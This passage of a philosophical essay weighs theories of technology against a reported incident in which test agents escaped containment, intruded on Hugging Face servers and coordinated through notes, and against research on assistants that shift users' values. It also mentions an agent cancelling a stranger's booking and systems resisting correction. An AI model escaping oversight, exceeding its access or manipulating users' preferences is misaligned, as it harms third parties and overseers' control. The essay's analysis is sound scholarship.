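4. People come to appear as resources too, as when managers speak of "human resources", and they forget that things could appear in any other way.
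5. Therefore the greatest danger lies in this understanding and not in any particular machine.

Heidegger says that the threat does not come first from machines that might kill people. He rejects the idea that technology is a neutral instrument outside us, and he treats the opening of a flower and the making of a silver cup as two ways of bringing something forth. To that extent, he is a critic of both the human–technology and the natural–artificial divides. But he also draws a sharp line between human beings, who can understand what it is for things to be, and animals, which he thinks cannot. He would be very unlikely to put a language model on the human side of that line.

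ExploitGym is easy to describe in Heidegger's terms. OpenAI produced tens of thousands of agents to measure certain abilities. The agents then treated whatever they could reach, including one another, as a means to a score. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents with little computing time left to sacrifice their own results for the group. On Heidegger's view, only people can understand something as a resource, so the agents' behaviour reflected how the people who set the test had understood things.

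Heidegger observed that people become more eager to master technology as it threatens to escape their control, and OpenAI's list of new monitors and barriers might be an example. In a later address, he recommended what he called releasement rather than tighter control. Releasement means using devices without letting them decide what matters.

The American philosopher Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), applies these ideas to genetic engineering and AI as well as nuclear weapons. He borrows Heidegger's distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear has an object, such as an approaching bear, while anxiety has none and comes from no longer feeling at home in the world. Thomson suggests that people may learn something from their anxiety about technology, but only if they step back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once.

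He also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which most people at least accept a simple answer, which is never to use them again. He points out that this answer depends on people deciding whether to use the weapons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for anyone's decision, so the same answer would work for them only if people declined to run such agents at all.

This case gives some support to the advice to step back. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the July outage, before its staff understood what the agents had been doing. A longer pause would have helped if somebody had used it to ask why agents were leaving one another notes, but that is an ordinary engineering question that doesn't require a theory of enframing.

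The theory is also too general to be much of a guide. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger notoriously said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. The differences between the two matter more than anything they have in common, and his account leaves them out. It would also apply to the ExploitGym tests in the same way if every agent had stayed where it was supposed to be. Heidegger explains why people might regret living in a world of such tests, but he does not help them tell a safe test from a dangerous one.

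### Bratton and the human measure

In the lecture *After Alignment*, the American theorist Benjamin Bratton (2023) says that Heidegger "has it backwards". Heidegger regretted that technology estranges people from the world as it ordinarily appears to them. Bratton replies that this estrangement is how people discover their place in the world. Telescopes helped show that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and without computer models scientists could not have formed the idea of climate change. He expects AI to reveal equally unwelcome truths.

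Bratton therefore objects to making human wishes the measure of machine intelligence. He notices that two popular complaints about AI seem to contradict each other, one that it merely reflects human society, including its prejudices, and the other that it departs dangerously from human values. He thinks AI does both, and that resemblance to us is a poor standard in either case. An AI that perfectly served the worst human wishes would be horrible. People may also be wrong about what a habitable planet requires, and an AI that only agreed with them could not correct them.

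Bratton wants alignment to run in two directions. AI should learn from what is wise in human culture, and culture should adjust to what AI discovers. He accepts alignment as a way to make systems do their jobs, but denies that it is enough to guide the long-term development of intelligence. He wants that development to be guided towards a viable future for the planet.

Bratton goes further than the other writers in rejecting the divisions. Like Havlík, he counts artefacts as part of the evolution that produced their makers, but he does not infer that AI is harmless. He calls the view that it poses an existential risk "possibly very sensible", and says that AI has already departed from human culture. He also disagrees with Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror. He thinks that if AI is a mirror, it can show us things about ourselves that we cannot see.

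Bratton gave the lecture three years before the attack, so we can only guess how he would describe it. He could certainly say that alignment in the modest sense had failed. He might also be interested in what the agents invented within days: personal mailboxes, conventions for reserving shared equipment, and a way of signing messages so that no agent could pose as another. Nobody had designed this society, and people may learn something from it about how large groups of agents behave.

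But the agents' main discovery, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, was false. Hundreds of them worked for days on that belief. People corrected the mistake by looking at OpenAI's scorer, and they will need a similar way to check anything else that AI seems to reveal before they adjust their culture to it. Human wishes are also a reasonable standard here. Hugging Face did not want intruders on its servers, and that is a good reason to say the agents should have stayed out.

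Bratton's own standard has the same difficulty. A planet could be viable for bacteria but not for us, so somebody has to decide whom it should be viable for. At present, only people can debate that decision and be held responsible for it. His lecture is a good argument against flattering AI systems and narrow human aims, but he still needs some human judgment about which aims are better.

### Would better test environments be enough?

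All of these accounts can describe the attack in hindsight, so it is easier to tell them apart by asking what would happen if companies secured their tests properly.

| Account | If companies secured their tests | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with aims | Fewer incidents, but capable agents would keep finding new gaps | Capable agents usually stop at obstacles, without special training |
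| Vallor's mirror | No clear prediction about incidents; people would still mistake AI for a mind | People who rely heavily on AI keep their judgment |
| Normal technology | Incidents would become rare if controls kept improving | Agents repeatedly escape companies that use the best known controls |
| Gradual disempowerment | The main danger would remain | Institutions automate most of their work and still answer to people |
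| Enframing | The main danger would remain, perhaps less noticed | Hard to say, since almost any modern technology fits it |
| Bratton | No clear prediction; control is a useful tactic | AI reveals little that should change how people see themselves |

Only the agents-with-aims and normal-technology accounts make predictions about how often agents will escape, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would try to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, which supports the view that a model's circumstances matter a great deal.

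The result is weaker support for the claim that security alone would be enough. Instructions change what an agent tries to do as well as what it can do, so supporters of the agents-with-aims account can also cite the result. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave a problem when there are so many agents. If one agent in ten would otherwise try to break out, one in a thousand still would, which is 20 agents in a test with 20,000. In July, a single agent started the notes that hundreds of others later used.

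OpenAI also says that it had tested the barriers around its agents, and that the agents got through by combining flaws nobody had known about. Staff repaired the system in early July, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. So repairing known faults was not enough in this case. However, the monitoring system would have caught the agents even with the flaws unknown, if OpenAI had switched it on.

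Part of the disagreement is about the word "properly". If a test is properly secured only when no agent can get out, then by definition agents do not escape from properly secured tests, and the prediction is uninformative. Khlaaf's claim that basic practices would have prevented the attack is more useful if she specifies the practices in advance, because other companies can then adopt them and see whether their agents still escape.

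Other incidents give a little more evidence of where the danger lies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three from the same summer, in which agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real systems in ways nobody had specifically authorised. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, points out that in most of the cases it reviewed, people had given the agent network access, either on purpose or through a mistake in the settings, so it had not escaped from anything. Better settings would prevent the cases caused by mistakes but not those where access was intended, since many agents need a network to do their work.

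One of the coalition's examples came from real use, not a test. A consumer's agent, running on Claude, found that a gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and cancelled a stranger's without being asked. The gym should have had a better booking system, but an agent in daily use will meet many badly made systems, and its developers cannot secure them all. It therefore matters what the agent tends to do when it finds a weakness.

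Later disclosures are harder to interpret. The Indian Express article *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI revealed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. These cases show that the attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated incident. But any of them may have happened before the company improved its security, in which case it would not be evidence of whether the improvements work.

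OpenAI treats the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and is changing its training, barriers and monitoring together. That makes sense for preventing another attack, but if incidents fall, it will be unclear which change was responsible. Researchers could find out by putting the old and new models in the same well-isolated test, giving both some impossible tasks, and counting how often each tries to get out. If the new models hardly ever tried, better training would be partly responsible. If they tried as often as before and failed, the barriers would be what stopped them, and the company would have to keep those barriers strong enough to contain each new model.

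## Judging a technology that changes our values

Better barriers can keep an AI agent off other people's servers, but they don't stop a system from changing the people who use it. An ultrasound scan gives parents a decision their own parents never faced, and a chatbot that talks to someone every day may gradually change what that person wants. People judge a technology by their values, so a technology that changes those values also changes the standard they judge it by.

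### Border guards and gravity

Verbeek (2013), in *Technology Design as Experimental Ethics*, compares an ethicist who decides whether a technology is morally acceptable to a border guard. He thinks nobody can do this job any more, because postphenomenologists and Latour have shown that there is no boundary between humans and technologies to guard. In his view, treating technology as a threat to humanity is like morally judging gravity or language. Opposing either makes little sense, since human existence depends on both, and he thinks it depends on technology in a similar way.

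He therefore wants ethicists to "accompany" technologies, a term he takes from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. Such an ethicist works with a technology's designers and users to improve how people and the technology will affect each other, rather than judging it from outside.

Verbeek's example is a system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a potentially fatal lung disease. These patients need exercise, but too much harms them. Body sensors record their activity, and a website advises them how much to exercise. An ethicist acting as a border guard between humans and technology would ask whether the system was safe, reliable and not too intrusive. Verbeek also asks what living with it would be like. Patients might come to see their whole lives in medical terms, or feel responsible when the treatment went wrong. Designers could respond by letting patients check their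 condition only twice a day and requiring regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

This is good advice, but it does not depend on the claim that there is no boundary between people and technology. The arguments Verbeek relies on show only the weaker claim that people and technologies shape each other. An ethicist also doesn't need a boundary to reject a technology. Food becomes part of the body, and nobody can live without it, yet an inspector can still condemn a batch of meat because it will make people ill.

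The comparison with gravity works better for technology in general than for any particular technology. If technology helped make human beings what they are, it is odd to oppose all of it. But people have rejected many particular technologies, which they cannot do with gravity. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were in general use. Many countries ban cloning human beings, although nobody is known to have done it. Airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003, without any ban, largely because it was no longer profitable.

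Some technologies are much harder to give up than others. A city that switched off its electricity would soon have no running water. But people built the power stations and can replace them with others, which they cannot do with gravity. Even gravity can be a threat. A builder who puts a railing round a balcony has correctly judged that gravity is dangerous there, without being against gravity in general.

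Language is a better comparison, though it supports Verbeek's opponents. Hardly anyone is against language, but courts punish people for some uses of it, such as threats and slander. In the same way, someone can object to one machine without objecting to technology in general.

Verbeek accepts some of this. He says that some roles of technology are more desirable than others, and that people can still reject a technology. But then somebody has to decide that a technology is unacceptable, which is the job he said ethics should give up when he argued against treating it as a border guard between humans and technology.

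To explain how people can judge a technology that is already changing their values, Verbeek draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's lecture "What is Enlightenment?". Foucault objected to what he called blackmail, in which anyone who questions the Enlightenment is suspected of opposing reason and democracy. Verbeek thinks that people who blur the line between humans and technology are similarly suspected of giving up on ethics. Foucault proposed a "limit attitude", which means asking which parts of whatever seems universal and necessary are arbitrary. Verbeek argues that people cannot escape every influence technology has on them, but they can ask where a particular influence comes from, what it does and whether it could be different.

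The limit attitude is a sensible account of where critics stand. A judge lives under her country's laws and can still think one of them unjust. But it gives critics no standard for what counts as an improvement. Anyone who objects to the lung-monitoring system because it makes patients think about illness all day still needs a reason to believe this is bad for them.

### Can accompaniment stop a project?

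Verbeek writes that designers can anticipate a technology's influence on people, assess it, and deliberately build desirable influences into the product. In assessing it, they consider its intended and unintended effects, how strongly and how openly it influences people, and what results. Designers who follow this procedure could conclude that every version of a product would be bad, so accompaniment can, in principle, justify stopping a system before anyone builds it.

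In practice, an ethicist who works inside a project is poorly placed to stop it. She usually joins after someone has decided to start it, and her colleagues' jobs may depend on finishing it. She can recommend that they stop, but it may take somebody outside the project to make them. In medicine, regulators both advise drug companies on how to run their trials and later refuse to license the drugs that fail.

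Ethicists also have to choose which projects to accompany. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, points out that postphenomenologists have no agreed criterion for choosing the technologies they study. The newest ones may not matter most, and it is hard to say how much a technology will change people's experience before studying it. Working on one project also leaves less time for others, so a dangerous project might have no ethicist at all.

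Even a well-chosen ethicist has to predict how people will use a technology that does not exist yet. Verbeek admits that this is "a jump into an unknown future", and notes that speed bumps, meant to make roads safer, also attract skateboarders. Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* introduces several replies to a book in which Verbeek developed these ideas. In one reply, Ihde doubts that designers can find any simple guide to building good effects into things, and expects them to muddle through, because people use technologies in so many ways that nobody intended.

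The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel largely agrees with Verbeek's practical advice but doubts that it requires such drastic changes to ethical theory. He observes that laws also shape what people do, and people can judge a law morally without treating it as a moral agent. If he is right, ethicists can adopt accompaniment as a method and still reject a technology when necessary.

Muddling through is a reasonable way to deal with speed bumps, which the council can dig up again, but a bad way to deal with an AI system that might resist correction, because nobody may be able to undo the first serious mistake. Verbeek wants people to give up the idea that they can control technology and to aim more modestly at governing their relations with it. That advice is hard to accept when the danger is loss of control. Accompaniment does not imply that designers should not begin an experiment if nobody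 could reverse its worst likely result, but an ethicist could consistently add that rule.

### Frankenstein's second creature

In "Love Your Monsters", a 2011 essay about Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*, Latour similarly recommended that people care for their technologies as they do for their children. He thought the novel was misread as a warning against scientific pride. This reading is common, and the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* mentions the names "Frankenfoods" and "Frankenfish" for genetically modified products. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, Latour says that Frankenstein's crime was not that he invented the creature but that he "abandoned the creature to itself".

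This fits the attack on Hugging Face quite well, since OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for the agents.

Clive Hamilton's *Love Your Scapegoats* replies to Latour by rewriting the plot of *Frankenstein*. Frankenstein becomes an anxious assistant who flees in horror, while his chemistry professor, the real maker of the creature, stays and takes pride in it. The title suggests that Latour has blamed the wrong people. People horrified by a technology often had little say in making it, and its makers may love it too much to notice its faults. This is a strong reply, because Latour's advice to love one's creations would not have restrained the professor.

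An article in Physics World makes a different objection. In the novel, the creature says misery made him a fiend, and his misery came from human rejection. This objection counts only partly against Latour's story of bad parenting, since the first person to reject the creature was the man who made him.

A later episode in the novel is a better test of whether care is enough. The creature asks for a companion, and Frankenstein agrees and starts to make her. Then it occurs to him that she might be more dangerous than the first creature, that she has not agreed to her mate's promise to live far away from people, and that the two might have children, so he tears her apart before she is finished. The creature takes a terrible revenge, and Frankenstein may have chosen badly. But he had to choose whether to make her, and advice about looking after one's creations could not settle that, just as advice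 about raising children cannot settle whether to have any.

In *The “Political Ecology” of Bruno Latour*, Neyrat criticises Latour's recent thinking for promoting technological development. A parable about caring for a creature who is already alive does favour such development, because it starts after the decision to make him.

Parents influence what their children value, and most find that their children have changed them too. If AI systems change their users' values, developers need to do more than say that a system should serve its users' values.

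### Which values should an AI system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual alignment methods treat what people want as fixed. They imagine a woman called Alice who is worried about her health and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food, so the assistant has to disobey one of her instructions.

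The situation is worse if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although at the start she would have been horrified to learn what would happen.

Carroll and colleagues study such cases with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. At each step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$, the AI system takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function then scores the result. The extension adds the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the world and this cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$.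 The same event can therefore be worth 100 to a person in one cognitive state and −100 in another.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have, it is the natural one to choose. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when there is no such policy, and then developers have to decide whose evaluation counts. One possibility is to judge all $H$ steps by the values the person had at the start:

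$$\text{initial reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Another is to judge each step by the values the person holds at that step:

$$\text{real-time reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Systems that learn to recommend videos or articles from people's clicks come close to the second, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each one it shows him. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises real-time reward does best by converting him.

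Initial reward protects Bob only if he first interacts with the system before he believes the theories. If he already believes them, the system will keep him a believer, and win him back if he begins to doubt them. Initial reward can also give a system an incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

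### Keep and Shift

A simpler case shows how these two ways of counting can disagree. An assistant will have ten sessions with a user and can follow one of two policies, called Keep and Shift. Keep leaves her values unchanged and is worth 5 points a session by those values. Shift gives her new values, which she holds from the second session onwards. Each session of Shift is worth 1 point by her old values and 8 by her new ones.

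Keep scores 10 × 5 = 50 by her old values, and Shift scores 10 × 1 = 10. By the values she holds at each moment, Keep still scores 50, but Shift scores 73, with 1 in the first session and 8 in each of the other nine. Which option is better therefore depends on which values are used, and neither calculation contains a mistake. This makes the instruction "Do what the user wants" ambiguous, even when developers know exactly what she wants at every moment.

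Shift does better relative to Keep the longer she uses the assistant. If each session is judged by her values at the time, Keep earns $5n$ over $n$ sessions and Shift earns $1 + 8(n-1)$, or $8n - 7$. Keep is ahead after one session (5 to 1) and two (10 to 9), but Shift is ahead after three (17 to 15).

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will do best by changing the person, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making systems plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them trust its recommendations less later.

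They compare eight ways of deciding which policy is best. If the user's values would not have changed without the assistant, these give the following results for Keep and Shift.

| Notion of alignment | What counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The values she starts with | Keep, 50 to 10 |
| Real-time reward | The values she holds in each session | Shift, 73 to 50 |
| Final reward | The values she ends with, applied to every session | Shift, 80 to 50 |
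| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the assistant | Keep, 50 to 10 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The values she holds in each session, which the assistant may not alter | Keep, since Shift is not allowed |
| Myopic reward | The next session only | Keep, 5 to 1 |
| Privileged reward | The values that developers consider correct | Depends on which those are |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Depends on what doing nothing is worth |

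Final reward matters because Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles it. People read two answers and then say which they prefer, so this training can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information.

ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values. It then excludes any allowed policy if another allowed policy scores higher by some set of values and no lower by the rest. If doing nothing is worth 0 by both the old and the new values, Shift is allowed, since it earns 10 by the old and 80 by the new. But if the user would have had 5 points a session by her old values without any assistant, Shift is ruled out. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

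The example leaves out how Keep would score under the new values. If it scored 2 points a session, Shift would win by 80 to 20 under those values, and the user's earlier and later selves would disagree. If it scored 9, Keep would win by 90 to 80 under the new values, as it does by 50 to 10 under the old ones. Real-time reward would still favour Shift by 73 to 50, because a user whose values stay the same never acquires the ones under which Keep scores 9. Serving people's values at every moment can therefore lead to a result that is worse by every set of values involved, a possibility that Carroll and colleagues also note.

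Comparing 73 with 50 also assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If her new values only make her more enthusiastic about everything, perhaps each 8 should count as 4. Shift would then score 37, which is less than 50.

The numbers also do not include how the assistant changed her. The assistant might be a music app that plays Bach to a bored student until she loves it, or a betting app that gets a careful saver to enjoy gambling. The same figures could describe both, but most people would welcome the first change and condemn the second. Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable.

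### Which changes are legitimate

A later paper, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral judgments to help specify which ones developers should respect. If someone answers a moral question differently after thinking carefully about the information, an AI system should probably follow her later answer, and developers can give her earlier and later answers different weights. If her answers vary at random, developers need training methods that tolerate noise. To tell these cases apart, they have to find out why her answers changed.

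This helps distinguish the student from the saver, if she learned to hear something in the music and he fell for a trick. But an assistant can also choose which information a person thinks about, so the person might deliberate carefully and still reach the conclusion the assistant was steering them toward.

Refusing to change anyone also has drawbacks, which are larger when many people use the same system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants with fixed targets could tie users to values that are becoming obsolete and slow moral change in society. For example, an assistant that had learned its morals from popular opinion in 1950 might still advise women to leave their jobs when they marry. Such a system could do harm even without the loss of human influence that worries writers on gradual disempowerment. Keep leaves one user's values unchanged, but a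 million copies could prevent changes that people would otherwise have made.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as the task of governing how people's preferences change. It proposes several constraints, including that people endorse a change on reflection and that the system has only limited influence over them. The constraints should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a companion that remembers its user for years would have to meet more of them than a program that converts currencies. The paper accepts that developers still need a moral view about which changes are improvements.

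It is attractive to require that a user endorse a change on reflection, but the result depends on when she reflects. After Shift has changed her values, she reflects with the new ones and may be glad of the change. If she had reflected beforehand, she might have refused. Developers could require her approval both before and after. That would allow music lessons she had signed up for and exclude secret persuasion, but it would also exclude some good changes, such as ridding a bigot of prejudices he would never have agreed to lose.

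Verbeek's limit attitude has the same weakness. People who ask whether a technology's influence could be different may rely on values that the technology has already changed. They can reduce the problem by asking early and by listening to people who have not used the technology, though neither users nor non-users are bound to be right.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that when doing nothing is the only policy that passes their test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Someone who accompanied such a system from the start could reach the same conclusion and recommend that they stop. It would be reason enough that some of the people the system changed would be worse off by their earlier values, and that nobody could show why their later values should decide the matter. She would not also have to claim that the system was foreign to human life.
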